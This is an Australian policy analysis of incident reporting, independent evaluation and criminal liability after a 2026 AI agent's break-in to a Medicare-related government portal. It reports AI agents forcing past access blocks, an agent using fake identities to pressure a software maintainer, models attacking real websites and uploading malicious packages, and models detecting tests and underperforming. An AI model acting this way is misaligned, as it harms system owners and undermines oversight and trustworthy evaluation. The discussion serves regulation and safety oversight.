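To enforce safety duties, a regulator needs to know when something has gone wrong. Australia learned of the Medicare breach through an email from OpenAI. The government has since announced a duty of rapid notification, but hasn't specified a deadline, what counts as an incident or who should receive the notice. Recommendations 3 and 4 of the rapid review are the best guide to what officials are considering.

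Recommendation 3 is for the government to consider mandatory, "time-bound" incident reporting, meaning reporting with a legal deadline. Its examples of incidents are misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents". The latter presumably means cyber incidents that an AI agent carries out, which would include a break-in directed by a criminal. The June breach was an example of both kinds of incident.

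Bot Mutiny reports that recommendation 4 asks the government to explore ways to support timely reporting of incidents and near misses, such as protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for AI developers and others who disclose them. Only this recommendation mentions near misses, so the reviewers may have expected companies to report them voluntarily, although recommendation 3 is worded broadly enough to cover them too.

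### The duties Australia already has

Three federal laws already require organisations to report some cyber incidents or data breaches.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses above a turnover threshold, and those responsible for certain critical infrastructure | Paying a ransom after a cyber incident, or learning that someone has paid it for them | 72 hours after paying or learning of the payment |
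| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Whoever is responsible for a critical asset, such as a power grid or a major hospital | An incident that significantly disrupts the asset | 12 hours after becoming aware |
| The same Act | The same | An incident with a lesser impact, for example on the confidentiality of the asset's data | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Privacy Act 1988 (the notifiable data breaches scheme) | Organisations and federal agencies that hold personal information | Unauthorised access, disclosure or loss that is likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable once there are reasonable grounds to believe it happened, with up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |

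None of these clearly obliged OpenAI to report the June incident. The ransom rule in section 27 of the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation) did not apply because nobody demanded or paid a ransom. Payment triggers that duty, so a company that refuses a ransom demand does not have to report the attack under section 27.

The critical infrastructure duty falls on whoever is responsible for the affected asset. A government statistics website probably does not qualify. Even if it did, the duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the breach.

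The Privacy Act has the same limitation. Investigators found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, so its notification scheme was probably never triggered. If the agent had copied patients' files, the duty to notify would still have fallen on Services Australia, as the agency holding them.

All three laws require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, which makes sense for ordinary hacking because hackers won't report themselves. But when an AI agent breaks in, its developer may be the only one with a record of what happened, and regulators can usually identify the developer and hold it to a reporting duty. A new duty on developers would therefore fill a gap in the existing laws.

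### What counts as an incident?

Parliament could require a report only when an incident causes serious harm. That would limit the number of reports, but it would miss most of what happened in 2026. A short deadline doesn't help if the law's definition of an incident excludes the event. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) looked at the American state laws, some of which set deadlines as short as 24 hours, and concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the laws' definition of an incident.

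LawAI, a legal research institute, examined whether those laws covered an AI agent's cyberattack on a company and found uncertainty at every step, including whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI argues that basic reporting should not depend on tests that lawyers can dispute at length. This is persuasive because a company has to decide whether to report within hours or days, when it knows least about the harm.

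The bill could instead list events that a company must always report, whatever harm they caused. A sensible list would include an AI agent's unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system and the theft of a model's weights. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats (2025)*, which draws on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research, also calls for AI companies to define incidents before any occur. But companies would have a reason to write narrow definitions, so the regulator should at least have to approve them.

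The list could also cover both harm that AI causes and attacks by outsiders on the AI itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)*, a study based on nine safety-critical industries, covers only the first. Separate forms could make sense, since engineers investigating a misaligned agent need different information from police looking for a thief. But a company should not have to work out which law applies before it can report an incident.

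*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would include the Medicare breach. It also recommends requiring companies to report near misses, which goes further than Australia's fourth recommendation.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a good example of a near miss. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from this or the 18 other unsanctioned actions it recorded, so a reporting threshold based on harm would have excluded all 19, even though developers and regulators could learn a lot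 from an incident like this one.

Near misses are harder to define than break-ins. Agents browsing the web often run into blocked pages, and a report isn't needed each time one gives up. The bill could require a report when an agent keeps trying to get around a block, or uses deception to do so. That would cover the failed attempts by OpenAI's model at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which were a useful warning of what the same model did next.

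### When does the clock start?

Suppose Australia had already required developers in June to report a break-in by one of their agents within either 72 hours or 15 days. The table shows the deadline under each limit, counted from the break-in and from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The company's email arrived on 10 September.

| Clock starts | 72-hour deadline | How late the email was | 15-day deadline | How late the email was |
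|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | 22 June | 80 days | 4 July | 68 days |
| Internal record, 12 August | 15 August | 26 days | 27 August | 14 days |

OpenAI would have missed all four deadlines, but it could realistically have met only the two in August, because on 22 June and 4 July nobody at the company seems to have known about the break-in. Some people might like a deadline that runs from the event, since a company could comply only by watching its agents closely. But under such a rule, a company that discovers an old incident has already broken the law, so it has less reason to report quickly and more reason to keep quiet.

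A clock that starts at discovery is fairer, but it does nothing about slow detection, and a company that never looked for incidents could comply indefinitely. If OpenAI had reported at the very end of a 72-hour limit, the government would have heard on 15 August, 57 days after the break-in rather than 83. OpenAI would have complied with the reporting rule throughout, even though nobody there seems to have known about the break-in for up to 54 of those days.

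Parliament can address detection separately by requiring developers to monitor agents while they run and to search old records at set intervals. GovAI also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, which matters because deleted logs can't be searched. The reporting period could then start when the company knew or reasonably should have known of an incident.

"Discovery" also needs a definition. The documents show that OpenAI had an internal record by 12 August, but not when an employee or an automated search first flagged the run. A company could delay its reporting deadline by treating every early sign as unconfirmed.

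Whether Services Australia reported promptly depends on when the clock starts. Its staff read OpenAI's email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, according to Information Age, so a 72-hour limit from that moment would have run out on Monday afternoon. The agency told ASD on Tuesday, which was late by that measure but prompt if the clock started when the agency confirmed the weakness.

A reporting deadline that runs from reasonable suspicion would be harder to manipulate. Parliament should be careful about borrowing from the Privacy Act, which allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email would have fallen within that period.

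### How many hours, and what goes in the report?

Speed mattered in the Medicare case mainly because the weakness the agent had used stayed open, as far as the published documents show, until Services Australia began work on it in September. Anyone else could have found it in the meantime. A 15-day limit is too long when a weakness is open or an agent still has access, but it may be adequate for a near miss inside a company's own test system.

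Companies would not have to finish investigating within 72 hours, which they will say is too little time, if the law asks for a short first notice and a fuller report later. A business reporting a ransom payment need only include what it knows or can find out "by reasonable search or enquiry". Operators of critical infrastructure can report by phone first and follow up in writing. In August, OpenAI could have sent a useful first notice saying that one of its models had entered a government server and that the company did not yet know what the model had taken, and giving a contact to call.

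A standard form could make notices clearer by first asking whether an AI system had entered a computer without permission, and when. OpenAI's email mentioned a model but said it had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", which sounds more like research than a break-in. Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Who should hear about it?

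PM&C listed "pathways, and systems" for reporting, alongside obligations and thresholds, in the review's terms of reference. At least five bodies have some claim to be told first: the affected agency, ASD, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the proposed regulator. A developer should have to contact only one of them, and that body should take reports at any hour and pass them on to the others.

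ASD or the Coordinator would be the best first contact for a break-in, because the urgent task is to fix the vulnerability. The Safety Institute would be better placed to understand a report of an agent deceiving its developer in a test. To enforce the deadline, the regulator needs to know that a report exists and when it arrived. It is harder to decide how much more the regulator should see, because companies may tell a body that can penalise them as little as possible.

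The announced duty is to notify the government. That suits a case like the one in June, where the victim was a government agency, but the next victim could be a private hospital in Perth. If the developer tells only the government, the hospital depends on officials to pass on the warning before someone else uses the same weakness. The bill should require the developer to notify the government and the affected organisation directly, at the same time.

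An alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with time limits such as 72 hours for notifying customers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A rule that covers only customers would leave out many victims, because an AI agent can break into the systems of an organisation that has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

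The public can reasonably learn of an incident later than the victim does, because announcing a weakness before it is fixed invites others to exploit it. But the delay needs a time limit. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The regulator could publish a short notice once the affected organisation has fixed the problem, or after a set period if it has not.

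The Cyber Security Act created a Cyber Incident Review Board that could also examine the worst cases. The board reviews certain incidents after the event and can require some organisations to produce documents. Its final reports leave out sensitive information, which is better than withholding the entire report, as the government did with the rapid review.

### What limited use protection does

Limited use protection restricts what the government may do with information a business provides about a cyber incident. Under the Cyber Security Act, a business affected by a significant incident can voluntarily report it to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Officials may use the information to help the business, respond to the incident and brief ministers. They may not use it to investigate the business or take enforcement action against it for a civil or regulatory breach.

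Officials may use the information in a criminal investigation, but prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence in court against the company that gave it. This ban has exceptions for companies that lie in the report or obstruct officials, and it does not cover royal commissions or coroners' inquiries.

This protects the information a company reports, but a regulator can still use the same facts against the company if it gets them from a witness or from the company's own servers. A safe harbour would go further and spare the company some or all of the penalty.

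The existing scheme would not clearly have covered OpenAI. The Act protects an "impacted entity", a business in Australia on which an incident has a direct or indirect impact. OpenAI could argue that the breach affected it indirectly, through lost money and a damaged reputation, but Parliament plainly had victims in mind. OpenAI also wrote to Services Australia, while the protection covers information that a business gives to the Coordinator (similar rules apply to ASD). Recommendation 4 would therefore be more than a small extension, because it would give a protection designed for victims to the company behind an incident.

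### Does it encourage candour or shield wrongdoing?

The argument for candour is stronger for AI developers than for ordinary victims. Customers often notice when a bank is hacked, but the only records of the OpenAI agent's run that anyone was examining were OpenAI's own. The company's first account left out credentials that it later admitted the model had retrieved. It may not have known about them in September. But a company that expects anything it reports to be used in a penalty case will have lawyers remove whatever it is unsure about, and officials need those uncertain details to respond to a breach.

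Aviation is the usual model. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent breaches if the pilot reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. In *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026), an Nvidia executive says that SAFE follows NASA's system and that the software running an agent serves as its flight recorder. However, SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so companies that report frankly don't get the protection that pilots do.

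The argument against limited use protection is that a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting its own failures. Suppose OpenAI had reported the break-in promptly, under full protection. Its report might contain the best evidence that it had run an experimental agent without proper safeguards, but the regulator could not use that evidence against the company. If the regulator also had no power to demand OpenAI's logs, it would have almost no case, and the protection would work much like immunity.

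If the regulator could demand the logs, it could build the case from those instead, and the protection would do little more than delay it. The objection is therefore weaker if the regulator has strong investigative powers, but the government has not yet announced any such powers.

However strong its powers, a regulator can't investigate an incident it doesn't know about. The current Act stops the Coordinator from passing on protected information for a civil investigation. The restriction doesn't cover information that has lawfully become public, so a regulator could have started from Albanese's press conference in September. But many incidents will never be publicly announced, and for those the law should at least let the regulator learn that a company has reported an incident and which system it involved.

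Recommendations 3 and 4 can work together, as similar rules already do for ransom payments. A business must report a payment within 72 hours, faces a civil penalty if it doesn't, and gets limited-use protection for what it reports. The protection does not excuse a failure to report. A similar rule for AI developers could protect only reports that are on time and honest. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI's email would have come 26 days too late to qualify, which seems fair.

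It is hard to know how much more companies would disclose if Australia gave them a safe harbour. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 without a special protection for AI developers, although OpenAI did so under considerable pressure after the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody knows how many incidents companies kept to themselves. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which is sensible given how little evidence there is. Parliament could give the protection an expiry date and renew it only if the regulator learned things from companies' reports that it would not have learned otherwise.

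### Billions of runs

OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. To use invented rates, if one run in a million contained something reportable, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. If "misaligned behaviour" included every small lie or ignored instruction, the rate might be closer to one in 10,000, or 100,000 reports for every billion runs. Even a low rate would produce more reports than a small regulator could handle.

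Too many reports would be dangerous because officials could miss the serious ones. Services Australia overlooked the significance of even a single email. A company afraid of penalties might report everything, which would leave officials to find the serious cases and give the company a defence if they failed.

Parliament could limit this by matching the deadline to the event. If an agent entered an outside system, the company would have to file a separate report within hours or days. For lesser misbehaviour inside the company, the regulator would learn more from a quarterly summary with totals and a few full examples than from thousands of separate forms. A company could also group runs in which the same model failed in the same way, as long as it still told every affected organisation.

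Searches of old runs need their own reporting rule. An automated search can flag thousands of suspicious runs overnight, most of them harmless, and it would be unreasonable to start a 72-hour reporting clock for each one. The clock could start when a person reviews the run and suspects an incident, with a separate limit on how long a flagged run may wait for review. Without some allowance like this, the easiest way for a company to avoid missing deadlines would be to stop doing these searches, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach through one of them.

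## How would independent evaluation of AI models work?

Frontier AI companies would have to "allow independent evaluation of their AI models", Xinhua reported. Because the duty is only to allow evaluation, a company could comply even if nobody ever evaluated its models. News reports of the announcement do not specify who would pay, whether evaluation would take place before or after a model's release, how often it would be repeated or what would follow a bad result.

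It is also unclear who would evaluate the models. White reports that the regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute on technical oversight, but calls the requirement "third-party model evaluation", which could mean evaluation by a private laboratory.

### From access to a report

A thorough evaluation involves several different jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Getting access. An outsider with an ordinary account can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Evaluators learn much more from a version with the safeguards switched off, from records of earlier runs, and from the model's raw chain of thought (the notes it writes while working out an answer).

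2. Testing for dangerous capabilities. The evaluators find out whether the model can do something harmful at all, for example by giving it a practice network to break into. They want the safeguards off for this, because a model that refuses to hack may still know how.

3. Testing behaviour. Here they look at what the model does when nobody asks for harm. They might ask it for a spending figure, block the page it needs and count how often it tries to force its way in. This is the test that OpenAI's agent failed for real in June.

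4. Testing safeguards. The evaluators play the attacker and try to defeat the company's protections. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

5. Writing a report, which should cover what the evaluators could not test as well as what they found.

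Evaluators can also check a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought too small and too loosely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

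A pass or fail mark would not have shown that distinction. If the Australian regulator wants to know whether a company manages its risks well, it should worry about a correct conclusion based on poor evidence, because the company may reach a wrong one about its next model.

### Why testing the public product isn't enough

The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model without the full safeguards. An evaluator testing ChatGPT in June would have examined a different model with different protections, and could have passed that model in good faith.

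Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made the same point about the Hugging Face intrusion. Its 2026 paper, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo has an interest here because it was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, but its argument fits the Medicare case well.

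Apollo also notes that many risks depend as much on how a company runs its models as on the models themselves. For the June breach, it would have been useful to know whether agents in training could reach the live internet, whether anyone was monitoring them, and how long an alert would go unread. An inspector could find this out by reading settings and talking to engineers, without testing the model.

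Inspections of this kind are feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so it could assess the risk from agents used inside the companies. The assessment window closed on 16 March. Three months later, an agent from one of the four companies broke into the Medicare portal. The breach suggests that yearly inspections would leave long gaps, but it doesn't discredit METR's work, which may not have covered agents in training.

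The evaluation duty therefore has to cover unreleased models. The bill could also require evaluations after specific events rather than on a fixed schedule, for example when a company gives agents live internet access during training.

### What companies allow now

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

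OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal between assessors.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluators get | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
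| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

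Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

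Access to staff is worth insisting on because employees know things, such as which monitoring system everyone ignores, that an outsider could read documents for months without learning. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most people from reporting a problem with their employer.

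Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but argues that the arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

In September, before the METR team moved into Anthropic, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

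METR published a review calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which evaluators who wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. That partly answers this objection. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's integrity can't prevent that. An Australian law could stop companies from revoking an evaluator's authority, at least if they want to keep selling in Australia. This is probably the strongest reason to require by law what two of the leading companies already do by choice.

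### What the evaluators may publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

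That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, much as Australians do when they can read the rapid review's recommendations but not its findings.

The restriction on Transluce matters more for a case like the Medicare breach. If its staff found that an internal-only OpenAI model habitually broke into websites, they could tell OpenAI but could not publish the result. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI denied.

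Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's monitoring is poor. Without a maximum delay, OpenAI could keep any finding quiet for as long as the fix takes.

Parliament could solve much of this by giving the regulator a legal right to the unredacted report. Officials can protect trade secrets, and they need the evidence more than the public does. The public version could leave out confidential details, as long as the regulator agreed that each cut was necessary.

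### Models that recognise a test

Even with better access, evaluators would still face the main technical problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may work out that it is being tested and so behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness affects how models behave. A model can also hide its abilities. Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) mentions experiments in which AI detected a test and underperformed.

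To illustrate the effect on behaviour tests with invented numbers, suppose a model tries to force its way past a block in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would see the bad behaviour in 5% of the remaining 20% of tests, or 1% of all tests. In 1,000 tests they would count about 10 attempts, while 1,000 real tasks would produce about 50. Running more tests would not help, because it would only measure the 1% rate more precisely.

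In 2026 some of Anthropic's models seem to have made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The test environment had accidentally misled the models, presumably by presenting live systems as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

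These models ran without the usual cyber safeguards because the evaluators wanted to see what the models could do. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. An Australian evaluation duty could therefore cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, unless evaluators have to prove that their test environments are sealed before they turn off any safeguards.

Because some models recognise tests, evaluators can rely less on staged tests and more on records of what a model did in ordinary training and internal use. Those records are harder for the model to have faked, because it had less reason to think anyone was evaluating it. Raw chains of thought sometimes show that a model suspects a test, but a model can also keep its suspicions out of them. Transluce will see transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and Apollo will examine both internal use and whether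 reasoning about subversion would be detectable. The approach has already worked once, when OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records like these. However, it depends on deep access, which is the kind companies are slowest to give.

### What the Australian institute can do

The Australian AI Safety Institute's stated role suits it to independent evaluation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources tasked it with studying how developers build and train their models, and Ayres and Charlton promised it would deliver technical assessments and publish research. It was due to be running by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*, and in July Charlton called it "a national testing capability".

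Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and Royal Australian Air Force reservist. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, described two of its projects in July. One, with the Gradient Institute, is about the risks of many agents interacting. The other, with the national science agency CSIRO, is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on their users' goals and values. Both subjects are relevant to the June breach, but neither project is the same as examining an unreleased model inside a company that would prefer to keep it private.

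Money is the obvious constraint. The table uses Weatherall's approximate figures in Australian dollars, and the last column divides them by year.

| Country | Funding for its institute | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | A$115 million if spread over four years |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
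| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | A$7.4 million |

On that assumption, the British institute gets nearly 16 times as much as the Australian one. A frontier model costs the same to test in any country, so Australia's smaller population doesn't justify the gap. Singapore spends more than Australia with less than a quarter of the population. In October, OpenAI was spending enough on the search of its old records to use up the Australian institute's annual budget in about ten days.

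If each employee cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 29 people and no computers. That figure is a guess, and probably low for people with these skills. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Teams of that size at four developers would take 24 of the 29, leaving five for everything else the Institute does, including advising regulators and working with its foreign counterparts. The government set this budget before it planned any evaluation duty, so it may well increase the amount. Weatherall reports that an increase had strong support at a July forum on AI safety.

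### Test, accredit or borrow

The government could have the Institute do the testing itself. Its staff would work for the public, could hold security clearances and would have no commercial reason to be lenient with a developer. They could also run tests that evaluators abroad are unlikely to run. For example, Services Australia could give them a sealed copy of the Medicare portal as it was in June, to see how each new agent behaves when the portal blocks it. But a full evaluation of every frontier model is well beyond the present budget.

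Accrediting outside evaluators would avoid the staff shortage in Canberra, but not the worldwide one. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a new law could easily end up relying on the same few dozen people. The bigger danger is that companies choose their own examiners. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than US$5 billion before appointing it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, but an accredited evaluator should not be able to negotiate its sale to a company it examines.

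It would be better for the regulator to choose the evaluator from an approved list and charge the developer for the work. Transluce avoids one conflict by accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space, but a permanent national scheme can't run on donated labour. The conditions for approval could build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard on minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms at OpenAI. Australia could add requirements for sealed test environments and for a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job with a company it has examined. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The regulator could check for expertise and repeatable tests before approving an evaluator.

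The cheapest option is to rely on testing by allies. Australia already takes part in joint testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain has far more money for this work than Australia is likely to find. Australia has little reason to repeat good British tests for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so in either country. But a foreign institute chooses its own priorities and may have agreed with a company not to share what it finds. Its report might also be hard to use in an Australian court, especially if the people who wrote it could not give evidence.

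Australia will probably need to combine several approaches. Accredited evaluators could work inside the companies, allies could supply most of the capability tests, and a small team at the Institute could read the full reports and run its own spot checks. The Institute's work could realistically be done by 20 or 30 people, although they would still need a budget for computing.

None of the options specifies what should happen after a bad result. If a poor report automatically led to a penalty, companies would give evaluators as little as the law allowed and dispute every finding. The regulator could instead set a deadline for fixing the problem, check that it was met, and penalise only companies that refuse access, mislead evaluators or miss the deadline. It would need the power to stop a release in the meantime, and the plan does not yet include that power.

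## Could a company be prosecuted for what its AI agent does?

An Australian court can already convict a company of hacking, which is fairly straightforward if somebody at the company meant to break in. But the main computer offences depend on what the accused intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant its agent to enter the Medicare portal.

### The computer offences

The federal offences are in Part 10.7 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The table covers the three closest to a break-in by an AI agent. Part 10.7 sets prison terms, which federal law converts into fines for companies. The last column uses the rates that applied in June 2026.

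| Offence | What the accused did | What the accused intended or knew | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 478.1 | Caused unauthorised access to restricted data, or a change to it | Intended the access or change, and knew it was unauthorised | 2 years in prison | A$198,000 |
| Section 477.2 | Caused an unauthorised change to data | Knew it was unauthorised, and was reckless about whether it would impair data or access to data | 10 years in prison | A$990,000 |
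| Section 477.1 | Caused unauthorised access, a change to data or disruption to communications | Knew it was unauthorised, and intended to commit or help a serious offence by it | The penalty for the serious offence | Depends on the serious offence |

Recklessness is the least demanding of these states of mind, but it still requires that the accused knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification. Someone who never thought about the risk is not reckless in this sense.

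These offences work well against misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's records, the criminal intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The criminal also causes the access, even though the agent carries it out, because under Part 10.7 a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it.

### The June incident, element by element

Prosecutors could probably prove the conduct required by section 478.1. OpenAI built the agent, gave it a task and connected it to the internet, which looks like a substantial contribution to what the agent did. The company's location would not prevent a charge, because the agent reached a server in Australia and, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes, these offences also cover conduct outside the country.

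Lawyers would dispute whether the files were "restricted data", which means data behind an access control system. The portal was public, and OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had got in "without a private account or password". A defence lawyer could argue that the files therefore had no working access control. This seems weak, because the agent was repeatedly blocked and the files were not meant for the public, but prosecutors would still have to identify the control that the agent got around.

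The small test file that the agent left on the server also counts as a change to data, because the Code's definition includes additions. But section 477.2 would apply only if someone at OpenAI knew of a substantial risk that the change would impair something, and a small test file is poor evidence that anyone did. Section 477.1 is even less likely to apply, because looking up spending on skin medicines is not a serious offence.

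Intention and knowledge are harder to prove. OpenAI had asked for a figure that its models were supposed to find in published statistics. Its security team had a record of the break-in by 12 August, but learning about an intrusion eight weeks later does not make it intentional. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the law firm Sparke Helmore's analysis of the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, also concludes that intention could be difficult to prove when AI acts of its own accord.

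A jury might easily infer that a human researcher who tried one way in after another until something worked knew the access was unauthorised, but a court cannot convict software, or use its state of mind to convict somebody else. After an Australian's AI agent was told to book a gym class and hacked the gym's website, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney said, "Only a legal person can be liable at law." The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* listed the user, the developers of the agent software and the company behind the model among those who might be to blame. The Medicare case is simpler in this respect because OpenAI was all three.

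### Finding fault in a company

Part 2.5 of the Code sets out whose conduct and state of mind count as a company's own. According to the text in CJAD's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, a company can be guilty of any offence, and is fined if the offence is punishable only by imprisonment. Legal 500's *Australia White Collar Crime* explains that prosecutors must prove both the physical element and the fault element against the company.

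A company is responsible for the physical element of an offence if an employee, officer or agent commits it while acting within their authority. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person who acts for someone else, so an AI agent does not qualify. Prosecutors would have to rely on what OpenAI's staff did when they set up and ran the model.

For intention, knowledge or recklessness, they must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. They can do this in four ways:

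- The board of directors carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A "high managerial agent" did so. This is someone senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy, and the company has a defence if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

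Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's board or senior managers approved the break-in, so prosecutors would probably rely on the company's culture. The Code, as extracted in the International Trade Administration's *Business Ethics*, defines culture to include an attitude or practice in just the part of the company where the relevant activity took place. If researchers on one team had seen agents break through other people's access controls and done nothing about it, that could be important evidence. Running an experimental agent on the live internet without the full safeguards is some evidence of such a culture, but it does not show that anybody tolerated hacking.

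These rules make a company responsible for an offence it permitted. The defence could also argue, more basically, that there may have been no offence to permit if no human had the necessary intention or knowledge. Australian courts do not appear to have settled how the culture rules apply to an AI agent. Prosecuting OpenAI would be an uncertain first case, particularly because the best evidence is in the United States.

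Part 2.5 was already difficult before AI agents existed. When Attorney-General Christian Porter ordered a review of corporate criminal responsibility, the terms of reference cited the regime's complexity and its "challenges as a mechanism for attributing" fault. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) included illustrative amendments to all of Part 2.5 in its final report.

### Why OpenAI has not been charged

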